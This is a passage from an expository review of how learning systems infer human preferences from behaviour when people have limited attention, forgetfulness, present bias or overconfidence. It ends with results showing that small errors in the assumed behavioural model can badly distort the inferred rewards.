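A driver planning to overtake can safely ignore a car parked on the other side of the road. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, build on a theory in which people plan with a simplified picture of the situation, called a construal. A construal is the set of objects the person takes into account. The person makes the best plan for a world containing only those objects and then carries it out in the real one. Each construal has a score:

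score = real value of the resulting plan − number of objects + bias

The probability that the driver adopts a construal grows exponentially with its score. The bias term captures habits of attention, such as those of someone who learned to drive in southern California and may tend to overlook ice. The learner is given the driver's reward function and infers the bias. For each candidate bias, it calculates the probability of the observed route under each construal, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how likely the driver is to adopt that construal. It picks the bias that makes the route most probable.

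In a small grid world, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. A car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. With a bias of −10 per ice patch, the driver loses 11 points in all by attending to a patch, and so usually ignores it unless it puts more than 11 points at risk. In one layout, this driver crosses one patch and avoids another, while a driver with a bias of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

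Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the learner 125 routes from each. The learner inferred the biases about ice and cones well but often misjudged the one about parked cars. Overlooking a parked car is so harmful that the value of the plan outweighs the bias, and the driver attends to the car anyway. A bias that rarely changes behaviour is hard to infer from behaviour, even if it would be dangerous when it did.

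They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice as one who likes it. They gave the IRL learner the true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, which could be larger or smaller between cones. It could also adjust β, the discount rate and a rate of purely random moves. The best-fitting policy was noisier than the real driver and sometimes missed the goal. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the policy mostly avoided one of them.

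This failure occurs partly because the reward function can include only a few bonuses. An unrestricted reward function could always fit the driver's choices (the logarithm of the choice probabilities does), but it would imply that the driver likes particular squares of road, which would be useless for predicting behaviour on a different road.

A larger test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded driving. Planning separately for every construal would have taken too long, so Banerjee and colleagues hid all but one of the other vehicles from a single trained driving policy. The learner reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trajectories each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The surrounding traffic came from real recordings, but no human drove the observed car. The learner also knew the reward function throughout,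 so these tests don't show that it could infer preferences and attention together.

### Limited memory and false beliefs

People looking for a mislaid phone check odd places because they have forgotten where they last used it, but their search may be sensible given what they remember. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models this situation with a simulated person in a T-shaped maze, who has to look at an object in a side room, remember it, and walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a fixed chance of being erased. The person forms a belief from the remaining memories and chooses a good action given that belief.

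With a forgetting rate of 0, the person looks once and walks to the right arm. At 0.4, they stay longer to collect more sightings. A single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but the chance that at least one of three sightings lasts that long is 52%. At 0.7, the person often forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, they guess without looking. A learner that assumed perfect memory would have to treat the return trips as noise or as a preference for the side room.

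The learner sees the person's moves and what the person sees, and must infer both the forgetting rate and what the person currently remembers. Exact calculation is impractical because the number of possible memory histories grows too quickly. Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which tracks a limited sample of guesses at the forgetting rate, each with its own set of guesses about the person's memory. After every move, the algorithm simulates some forgetting in each memory guess, works out what the person would then believe, and gives more weight to guesses under which the observed move was likely.

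In simulations with forgetting rates from 0 to 1, the average error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. Some rates are hard to tell apart at first. When the true rate was 0.4, for example, the learner took a while to distinguish it from 0.6.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind the person of what they had seen, for a small penalty, or tell them where to go, for a larger one. It mostly left people alone if their forgetting rate was 0.3 or below. It gave more reminders and directions at moderate rates, and at 0.9 or above it relied on directions because the person would forget a reminder at once. The assistant already knew the goal, so it had to infer only what kind of help the person needed.

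Each simulated person follows a policy trained for their own forgetting rate, which gives them one implausible advantage. They look twice because they are, in effect, aware that they forget, but many forgetful people are not aware of it.

### A fast and a slow system

The models so far give the person a single reward function, but an older line of work allows two. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) adapts the popular distinction between a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. For a dieter, the fast system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the slow system values them at −1 and 1. The slow system makes the choice, but self-control lowers its reward by ψ for every unit of reward it denies the fast system. The donut is then worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the smoothie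 only if ψ is at most 2.

The dieter's choice depends on distance from the donut because the fast system discounts the future more steeply than the slow one. In Peysakhovich's simulation, ψ is 5 and the discount factors are 0.6 for the fast system and 0.99 for the slow one. A dieter choosing a snack to eat immediately takes the donut, because the cost of self-control is 5 and the slow system's gain from kale is only 2. If the snack is two steps away, the cost of self-control falls to 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 and the gain from kale is 2 × 0.99² = 1.96, so the dieter chooses kale. On a grid, the simulated dieter walks around the donut to reach the kale but eats the donut if they start close to it.

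Standard IRL inferred from these paths that the dieter likes donuts, because its model allowed no other explanation for eating one when it was near. An assistant relying on that inference would offer more donuts. A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only the fast system liked donuts. Results were mixed when the learner was wrong about whether the fast system anticipates the slow system's later restraint. The next section discusses the related distinction between naive and sophisticated planning.

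Peysakhovich treats the slow system's reward as what the person truly wants, and says the model supports clear conclusions about welfare only under that assumption. Treating the smoker's resolution, rather than her craving, as what she truly wants would be the same kind of assumption.

### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

A designer who can't identify the specific limit can still improve on a default β. Ghosal and colleagues measure β on known goals and fit a separate value for each type of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and emergency stops, in which the person halts a robot partway.

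In one simulation, β is 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. If two options differ by one unit of reward, a person picks the better one 52% of the time when β is 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time when it is 10. A learner that assumes a β of 1 predicts 73% in both cases, so it gives too much weight to the demonstrations and too little to the comparisons.

Comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low, even if β is the same for both. A demonstrator who acts almost at random could take any route, and most routes reveal little about the goal. With a comparison, the learner can ask the person to compare two routes that distinguish between its hypotheses.

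Fitting β also helps with some errors that aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, and people who were too optimistic about good outcomes. A fitted β improved the inferred rewards for the first two groups but not for the optimists, whose best-fitting β changed from goal to goal. Strongly optimistic behaviour didn't match the Boltzmann formula under any reward function the researchers tried. With extreme short-sightedness, many reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the right one.

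In a small study, seven people found demonstrations difficult because the controls were slippery. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was particularly helpful when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request.

### Lowering β for suspect answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) take this further in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* by giving every single comparison its own β. One of their examples is the Linda problem. Linda is a former philosophy student with a strong interest in social justice, and most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that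 the chosen answer reflects such a bias. A formula converts D into a β between 0 and 1:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

β drops to one half when D reaches the threshold t, and k sets how sharply it drops. With t at 0.5 and k at 10, an answer with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge assesses the chosen answer and not the question, so an answer that avoids the trap in the Linda problem still gets a β near 1.

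They tested the method on about 30,000 test cases covering many biases. They simulated the human labels, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. A language model fine-tuned with the adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning. With a fixed β of 0.1 or 1, the figure fell to about 1.8%. This drop is unsurprising because lowering β equally for all labels doesn't change which answer the majority favours.

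The results depend on how accurately the judge detects each bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples per bias to correct cases where it consistently got the direction wrong.

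Like Armstrong's proposal to rely on psychology research, this approach works best where psychologists agree on the right answer, as they do about the Linda problem. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. The method is also cruder than the models of attention and memory, because it discounts a biased choice but doesn't try to infer what the person would have chosen without the bias.

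### Language models as models of people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour, so a designer might use one to predict or interpret people's choices instead of writing a behavioural model by hand. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, for which they knew how often people had picked each option. The rational model in this test always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff.

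People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rational model. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rational model but only 0.61 with people's choices. The less capable language models tested were generally further from the rational model. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to human choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would do.

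A second test compared GPT-4o's inferences about preferences with people's. Participants in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with a rational model's, so people also seem to interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are. A language model can therefore seem to understand people well while making the same mistake they do. A learner that relied on it would risk overestimating β, which Ghosal and colleagues found to be more harmful than underestimating it.

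The error isn't built into language models. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambles, and it predicted people's choices about as well as purpose-built models did. The preference test of the five models in the 2025 paper dates from April and May 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current models. Horter and colleagues used a later model, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, to judge answers to a smaller set of questions, and it rated the biased answer as more biased than the correct one in 98% of pairs. But they had asked it to look for bias, which is a different task from predicting what someone will choose.

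## People who misjudge their own limits

People act differently when they know about their own limits. A forgetful shopper who knows they forget things writes a list, while one who doesn't know goes without a list and forgets the milk. A learner that has estimated only how bad someone's memory is can't predict whether they will write a list, and may mistake the list for evidence of a good memory. It therefore has to infer both the limit and the person's belief about it. Economists have studied this distinction most closely in the tendency to favor immediate rewards.

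### Present bias and the belief about it

Suppose people must choose in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that virtually everyone would pick the seven hours, but that most would put the work off if they could choose again on the morning of 1 April. This switch is an example of present bias, in which people give extra weight to what happens now and so abandon earlier plans. An ordinary discount rate can't produce the switch, because it gives the two dates the same relative weight whenever the choice is made.

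The usual model is called beta-delta discounting:

value = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the reward right now, u₁ the reward one period from now, and so on. δ is an ordinary discount rate, like γ in the kitchen example. β, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the future, and a β of 1 means no bias. In this section, β always means present bias, and the β of the Boltzmann formula is called the rationality parameter. With a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1, the eight hours feel like 6.4 on 1 April, so the person prefers them to seven hours now. In February, both options shrink by the same factor, so the person prefers the seven hours.

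A second number, β̂ ("beta-hat"), is the β that people expect to have in the future. Sophisticated people know their bias exactly, so β̂ equals β. Naive people favour the present today but expect to stop doing so tomorrow, so their β̂ is 1. Partly naive people know about the bias but underestimate it, so their β̂ is between β and 1.

### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example is a person who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. Missing the mediocre film is a loss of 3, the good one 5, the great one 8 and the one with Johnny Depp 13. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose. β is one half and δ is 1, so the person gives future losses half the weight of immediate ones.

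An unbiased person writes the report on the first Saturday, when the loss from missing the film is smallest. A naive person compares a loss of 3 now with a loss of 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and goes to the cinema. A week later, they go again because a loss of 8 next week feels like 4, which is less than a loss of 5 now. On the third Saturday, they go again because a loss of 13 next week feels like 6.5, which is less than a loss of 8 now. They write the report on the last Saturday and miss the film they most wanted to see.

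A sophisticated person works backwards. They can see that they would put the report off on the third Saturday, so if they don't write it on the second, they will write it on the fourth. They will therefore write it on the second Saturday, because losing 5 then is better than losing 13 later, which feels like losing 6.5. Knowing this, they can watch the mediocre film on the first Saturday, since the later loss of 5 feels like only 2.5.

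Partial naivety can be almost as harmful as full naivety. A person with a β̂ of 0.6 still writes the report on the second Saturday, but one with a β̂ of 0.7 waits until the fourth. Oddly, a person with a β̂ of 0.62 writes it on the first. A learner would therefore have to estimate β̂ quite precisely to predict what the person will do.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also reverse the example. The person has a ticket good for any one of the four films, so the reward is immediate. The unbiased person waits for the Johnny Depp film. The naive person plans to wait too, but gives in on the third Saturday, because a film worth 8 now beats one worth 13 later. The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday, and so expects to give in on the second, because 5 now beats 8 later. Expecting that, they use the ticket on the first Saturday to see the mediocre film.

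Suppose a learner knows the cinema's schedule but not the person's tastes, and assumes the person plans consistently. It would conclude that the person wrote the report on the day of their least favourite film and used the ticket on their favourite.

| Person | Writes the report | Inferred least favourite | Uses the ticket | Inferred favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Week 1 | Mediocre film | Week 4 | Johnny Depp film |
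| Sophisticated | Week 2 | Good film | Week 1 | Mediocre film |
| Naive | Week 4 | Johnny Depp film | Week 3 | Great film |

All three people have the same tastes, but the learner would infer them correctly only from the first row. It would conclude from the naive person's report that this person likes their favourite film least, and it might stop recommending Johnny Depp films.

A learner that already knew the costs would need another explanation for the dates, perhaps a steep discount rate. Any δ below about 0.61 per week would explain the fourth Saturday, but someone who always discounted that steeply would hardly care about next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) make this objection more generally in *Present Bias*, where they point out that someone who cared 1% more about each day than the next would give a day one year away only 2.6% of today's weight. No constant discount rate explains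 the second Saturday, because putting the report off on the first Saturday requires a δ below 0.6 and doing it on the second requires a δ of at least 0.625. The learner would therefore have to treat the sophisticated person's careful plan as a random error.

Even a small bias can do a lot of harm. With a β of 0.9, a naive person will keep putting off a task that gets 10% harder every week, because next week's cost always feels slightly smaller than today's. After 20 weeks, the task is nearly seven times as hard. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when costs are immediate, a small bias can severely harm only naive people. When rewards are immediate, it can severely harm only sophisticated people, who give in earlier and earlier, as in the ticket example.

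### Simulating a future self

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that considers both naive and sophisticated planners. Their simulated people discount a reward at delay d by 1 / (1 + kd), where k sets how steeply its value falls. This is hyperbolic discounting, an older model of present bias than beta-delta. The value of taking action a in state s, at a moment d steps ahead of the moment of planning, is:

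EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The person chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, with these values in place of Q-values. When they actually act, d is 0.

Naive and sophisticated people have the same tastes and the same discounting, and differ in only one argument of the program, the delay used to simulate a′. A naive person draws a′ from the policy for delay d + 1, as if their future self would still weigh everything as they do today, whereas a sophisticated person draws it from the policy for delay 0, because their future self will be choosing in what is then the present.

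In the example that Evans and colleagues use, Alice and Beth walk through a small grid of streets looking for lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop, one near the start and one on the short route to the café. Each restaurant has a reward on arrival and another one step later. For illustration, let a donut be worth 10 at once and −10 afterwards, and a vegetarian lunch −10 at once and 20 afterwards, with k at 1. Without discounting, lunch at the café is worth 10 and a donut nothing. From the starting point, the options look like this:

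| Destination | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 2 | 0.83 |
| Donut shop on the short route | 3 | 0.50 |
| Café, short route | 5 | 1.19 |
| Café, long route | 7 | 0.97 |

Alice is naive. She sets off for the café by the short route, but at the door of the donut shop a donut is worth 5 to her and the café only 1.67, so she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth 0.50 to her when she chooses her route, so she takes the long way round.

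A donut lover would have gone to the nearer branch of the donut shop, so the learner infers that Alice is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the donut shop. This single failure to reach the café therefore leaves the learner with a fairly narrow range of possible preferences.

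If a noodle shop on the way was closed, Beth may instead have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure, then settled for the café. The learner allows for this by inferring her beliefs along with her tastes. It starts with equal probabilities for a range of rewards, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and updates them all together.

In a third case, the same person eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by Beth's detour. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, whereas a model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. The 0.59 is not much above 0.5, and it would be higher if the prior made erratic behaviour less likely. The single café visit still outweighs the two donut shop visits because the detour is hard to explain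 unless the person was avoiding something.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations of a walk like Alice's or Beth's, and rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation highest. The second experiment left out this background and let 71 people write their own explanations. These participants mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also favoured those explanations. People seem to think readily of self-control only when they have reason to believe they know what the walker wants.

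In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of the answers favoured the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues note that this is close to the model's 59%, but it is compatible with an even split. Human judges are also an imperfect standard, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better one as a priority for further work.

### Why completion dates are not enough

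In the film example, a learner could tell the three people apart by when they did the task if it knew how burdensome the task was for them on each date, but usually it doesn't. Someone who pays a parking fine on the last day may have been procrastinating, or may have been waiting for a free moment in a busy month. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that completion times alone can't distinguish these explanations.

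In their model, a person has a fixed number of days to do a task. Each morning they see how pleasant or unpleasant the task would be that day, which is drawn afresh from a fixed distribution. They do the task if that day's draw is higher than the value they place on waiting. The learner has unlimited data, so it has the exact probability, for each day, that someone who hasn't yet done the task will do it that day.

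Under these assumptions, that probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's bias. Heidhues and Strack prove that for any sequence of probabilities that never falls, and any degree of present bias, some distribution of daily costs would lead a sophisticated person to produce that sequence. They prove the same for a fully naive person. Because the value of waiting depends on both the bias and the chance of a better day tomorrow, a change in the distribution can cancel a change in the bias. This is the same trade-off between planner and reward function as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Here the planner can vary only in its bias, discount rate and self-knowledge, but the learner still can't determine any of them.

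In one of their examples, an unbiased person and a sophisticated one with a β of 0.8 must pay a fine within 30 days, and they face slightly different distributions of daily hassle. The two people's chances of paying never differ by more than half a percentage point on any day. Both have a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't yet paid, so a rush at the deadline isn't evidence of procrastination.

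A learner can get an answer by assuming a particular shape for the distribution, but the answer then depends on that assumption. Heidhues and Strack considered an unbiased person whose daily payoffs were spread evenly over a range. They gave the learner five days of perfect data and the true average, spread and δ, so it had to guess only the shape. Four standard shapes led to estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82, although the true value was 1. The logistic shape, which the Boltzmann formula implies for a choice between two options, gave an estimate of 0.76. Some of the wrong models fitted the data almost perfectly, so the learner would have had no sign of the error.

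### Choices and statements that reveal more

Changing the options helps more than watching the same choice for longer. *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* (Freeman, 2021) shows that an extra opportunity can reveal self-knowledge even if the person never uses it. In the one-ticket example, suppose the schedule can include only the good, great and Johnny Depp films. If the great film isn't showing, a sophisticated person waits for the Johnny Depp film. If the cinema adds the great film, they foresee giving in to it and use the ticket on the good film a week before it. A naive person sees the good film if the Johnny Depp film isn't showing. If the cinema adds the Johnny Depp film, they plan to wait for it but give in to the great film. Adding an option that goes unused can make a sophisticated person act earlier but never later, and a naive person act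 later but never earlier. The learner doesn't need to know how much the person likes any of the films, but it does need to see the same person, or very similar people, choose with and without the added film.

Heidhues and Strack suggest measuring the value of waiting directly, for example by asking people each evening how much they would pay to have someone else file their tax return. The value of waiting should fall faster as the deadline approaches if people are holding out for an easier day than if they simply dislike doing things now. But the method needs a lot of data. For the unbiased person in the last example, five days of answers narrow β only to between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the learner knows δ. Twenty days of answers are enough to estimate β well if δ is known, but if it is unknown, a β of 0.84 still fits.

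Present bias is hard to separate from ordinary impatience in other data too. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated people who face pairs of situations in which an action has the same immediate utility but leads to different futures. Such pairs usually narrow β and δ down to a few possible combinations in principle, but in practice the data give a precise estimate of their product and poor estimates of each. Abbring et al. recommend looking for preference reversals instead, such as preferring one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year.

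O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) warn against relying on demand for commitment to show that people know about their bias. Paying to restrict one's future choices seems to be better evidence of this awareness, since naive people see no reason to do it. But a shopper who always buys small packets of crisps may be rationing themselves, or may believe every time that they won't want many. Savers may choose accounts that lock up their money because those accounts pay more interest.

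The absence of commitment also proves little. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even a sophisticated person with a strong bias never wants an earlier deadline, because each extra day is another chance that the task will be easy. A learner would therefore be wrong to take such a person's refusal of an earlier deadline as a sign of good self-control.

### How well people know their own bias

The most direct way to measure self-knowledge is to ask people what they will do and then see whether they do it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people for seven weeks. They chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when the time came. They wanted 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives a β of 0.83. Their predictions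 implied that they understood at most 24% of their bias, which corresponds to a β̂ of about 0.96 or more, close to full naivety.

The same experiment found a second error. People who had just finished some tasks wanted 4–12% fewer future tasks than people who had not yet started. They seemed to project their current tiredness onto a later day. People may therefore give a learner different answers about their plans before and after working.

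Augenblick and Rabin's method assumes that people are equally present-biased about work and money. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, dropped this assumption by paying everyone on the last day of a three-day experiment. On the first two days, the money was in the future, and on the third it was effectively immediate. The work could be immediate or delayed. Comparing these cases gives separate estimates of β for effort and money.

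For effort, β was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the exact model, and β̂ was between 0.80 and 0.88. For money, β was between 0.95 and 1.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Individuals differed widely around that average, with about as many leaning towards later money as towards earlier money. A learner that measured someone's present bias from their spending could therefore be badly wrong about their present bias for chores.

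These participants look much more self-aware than Augenblick and Rabin's, foreseeing perhaps 60% of their bias instead of 24%. The different treatment of money doesn't explain the gap, because participants appeared even more self-aware when Cerrone and colleagues reanalysed their data under the older assumption. The length of the experiment might matter, since predicting tomorrow's mood is easier than predicting next month's. The new estimates are also less certain than they look, because they come from 80 people, after exclusions for missing or inconsistent answers, and in the simpler analysis the difference between predicted and actual bias was not statistically significant.

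Both experiments found some naivety, so a learner that assumed full sophistication would probably be wrong about most people. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Fedyk in which people anticipated other people's present bias better than their own, so asking someone else may help. For example, a flatmate's guess about when the report will be finished could be more accurate than the writer's.

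It is less clear what such experiments measure. Researchers often have people make many decisions and carry out only one, chosen at random, as Cerrone and colleagues did. Reddinger (2025) found much stronger present bias when people made a single decision that was certain to count. Evidence also suggests that some of the bias comes from the difficulty of the calculation rather than a taste for the present. In experiments by Enke and colleagues, people showed almost the same hyperbolic pattern in equally complicated calculations that involved no delay, and the pattern grew stronger as the problems became more complex. If a person undervalues a delayed reward because the calculation is hard, a learner may need to help with the arithmetic rather than lock away the donuts.

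### Overconfidence about skill

Naivety is a mistake about one's own future actions. People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. In the recursion that Evans and colleagues use, a planner has to imagine both the next action, a′, which a naive person gets wrong, and the next state, s′, which an overconfident person gets wrong.

Suppose a cook can make an omelette, worth 6 to her, or a soufflé, worth 10 if it rises and nothing if it collapses. Her soufflés rise 40% of the time, but she thinks they rise 80% of the time. She makes the soufflé because she expects it to be worth 8, but on average it is worth only 4. A learner that uses the true odds, and assumes the cook does too, would infer that a risen soufflé is worth more than 15 to her. It might then help her make more soufflés, when she would be better off making omelettes or taking a cooking lesson.

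A learner that infers her beliefs as well as her tastes still can't separate the two using only her choices at home, because only their product affects what she chooses. A soufflé worth 10 with a believed success rate of 80% looks the same as one worth 20 with a rate of 40%. The learner also needs to see her choose where her skill doesn't matter, such as in a restaurant. If she turns down a soufflé there for a dish worth 12, a risen soufflé must be worth less than 12 to her. Since she chose to make a soufflé rather than an omelette at home, she must think her own soufflés rise more than half the time.

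In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine applied this idea to people controlling an unfamiliar machine. They assumed that a person acts sensibly given their beliefs about what the controls do, which may be wrong. The algorithm first estimates these beliefs from the person's errors on tasks with known goals. It can then infer what the person is trying to achieve with each action and substitute an action that achieves it. They tested the method in simulations and with 12 people. The method avoids treating a clumsy pilot's crash as intentional, but it relies on the pilot having the same false beliefs in the new task as in the known ones.

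In 2020, Ze Gong and Yu Zhang extended the approach to people who rate a robot's behaviour instead of controlling it. Someone who misjudges what a robot can do, perhaps because of how it looks, may give a low rating to a plan that serves them well. Gong and Zhang's method infers the rater's preferences together with the rater's beliefs about the robot. In their tests, it recovered preferences that other methods could get completely wrong by assuming the rater's beliefs were correct.

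A general overconfidence setting probably can't replace these specific estimates. A fitted rationality parameter failed for Ghosal and colleagues' simulated optimists, and real people may be overconfident about making soufflés but underconfident about driving.

Choosing the soufflé isn't proof of overconfidence, either. The cook might know that most of her soufflés collapse and make them anyway for the practice, in which case the learner would be wrong to treat her choice as an error. As with present bias, her predictions would help distinguish the two cases. If asked how many of her next ten soufflés will rise, an overconfident cook will say eight and one who is practising will say four.

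## What goes wrong when the assumed model of the person is inaccurate

A learner that allows for present bias or overconfidence still has only an approximate model of the person. Researchers could make learners safer by steadily improving their models if small errors in the model always led to small errors in the inferred preferences, but even a very good model would offer little assurance if a tiny error could reverse the inferred preferences. Collecting more data doesn't fix a wrong model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the learner still arrives at a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's.

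### How to measure the error

Skalse and Abate compare two planners: f, which the learner assumes, and g, which the person really uses. A person with reward function R behaves according to g(R). Given unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour under its own model, so f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model is robust if R′ is always close to R. In symbols, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

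d(R, R′) ≤ ε whenever f(R′) = g(R)

Here d is a distance between reward functions and ε is the largest acceptable error. The full definition adds some minor technical conditions, such as requiring that the person never does anything the learner's model rules out.

The choice of d matters a great deal. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance squares the difference in each reward, adds up the squares and takes the root, which is a poor guide to whether a learner would act well. Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC. It first removes everything that doesn't affect how a reward function ranks policies, namely potential shaping, redistribution and scale, and then takes half the Euclidean distance between what remains:

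d(R, R′) = ½ ‖s(R) − s(R′)‖

In the café example, s(R) standardises R by subtracting the average reward and scaling the result to length 1. The table compares the two distances for some pairs of reward functions. Each function is written as the reward for coffee, then the reward for tea.

| First | Second | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 50, 30 | 52.5 | 0 |
| 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
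| 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 | 0.014 | 1 |

A STARC distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from every other, so an error of 0.5 is about as bad as learning nothing. A small STARC distance guarantees that a learner optimizing the wrong reward function loses little, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

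### Errors in β, the discount rate and the dynamics

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a learner using the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly however wrong its rationality parameter β is, but loses this guarantee if the model is wrong in any other way. A wrong β doesn't affect the ranking because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

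The Boltzmann model does better if the learner only has to find the best policies and can get the rest of the ranking wrong. It then works for any person who takes the best actions most often and never completely rules out the others. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes the same limit. A naive dieter who usually stops for a donut doesn't meet the first condition. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error by either standard.

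The results for the discount rate are worse. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate proved that for almost any model with ordinary discounting, an error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a STARC distance of less than 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

In the kitchen example from the first section, the person's discount rate is 0.9, so grinding beans has a Q-value of 3.5, compared with 3 for tea. Suppose the learner knows β but assumes a discount rate of 0.8. From the person's choices, it can infer that grinding beats tea by 0.5 and that, once the beans are ground, coffee beats tea by 2. One reward function that fits assigns 11.5 to grinding, −10 to coffee and −12 to tea made after grinding, since the Q-value of grinding is then 11.5 + 0.8 × (−10) = 3.5. According to this reward function, the person loves grinding beans and hates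 coffee. At the real discount rate, the Q-value of grinding would be only 11.5 + 0.9 × (−10) = 2.5, so a learner that kept this reward function but corrected the discount rate would start serving tea.

A better guess at the discount rate doesn't remove the problem. If the learner assumes 0.89, it can explain the behaviour with rewards of 56.9 for grinding and −60 for coffee, which again favour tea at a rate of 0.9. A closer guess requires more extreme rewards to produce this error, but the theorem allows rewards of any size. If the learner already knew that grinding was worth −1, it would infer a value of 5.06 for coffee, close to the true 5. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still included.

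They prove a similar result for the dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. In one of their examples, a person on a slippery grid who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose the person gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. The person tries to step right because the average reward is 1. A learner whose model leaves out the slipping infers that the person likes moving straight right, when they actually dislike it.

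A small error in the model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. With a β of 1, a person who values coffee 0.01 more than tea chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A slightly wrong model could confuse these preferences, which have a STARC distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model that varies smoothly with the reward function avoids this problem. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, since someone could value coffee at 100.01 and tea at 100. But STARC ignores scale, so this mistake counts as a complete reversal even though the person loses only 0.01 by getting the wrong drink.

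### Why β still matters in practice

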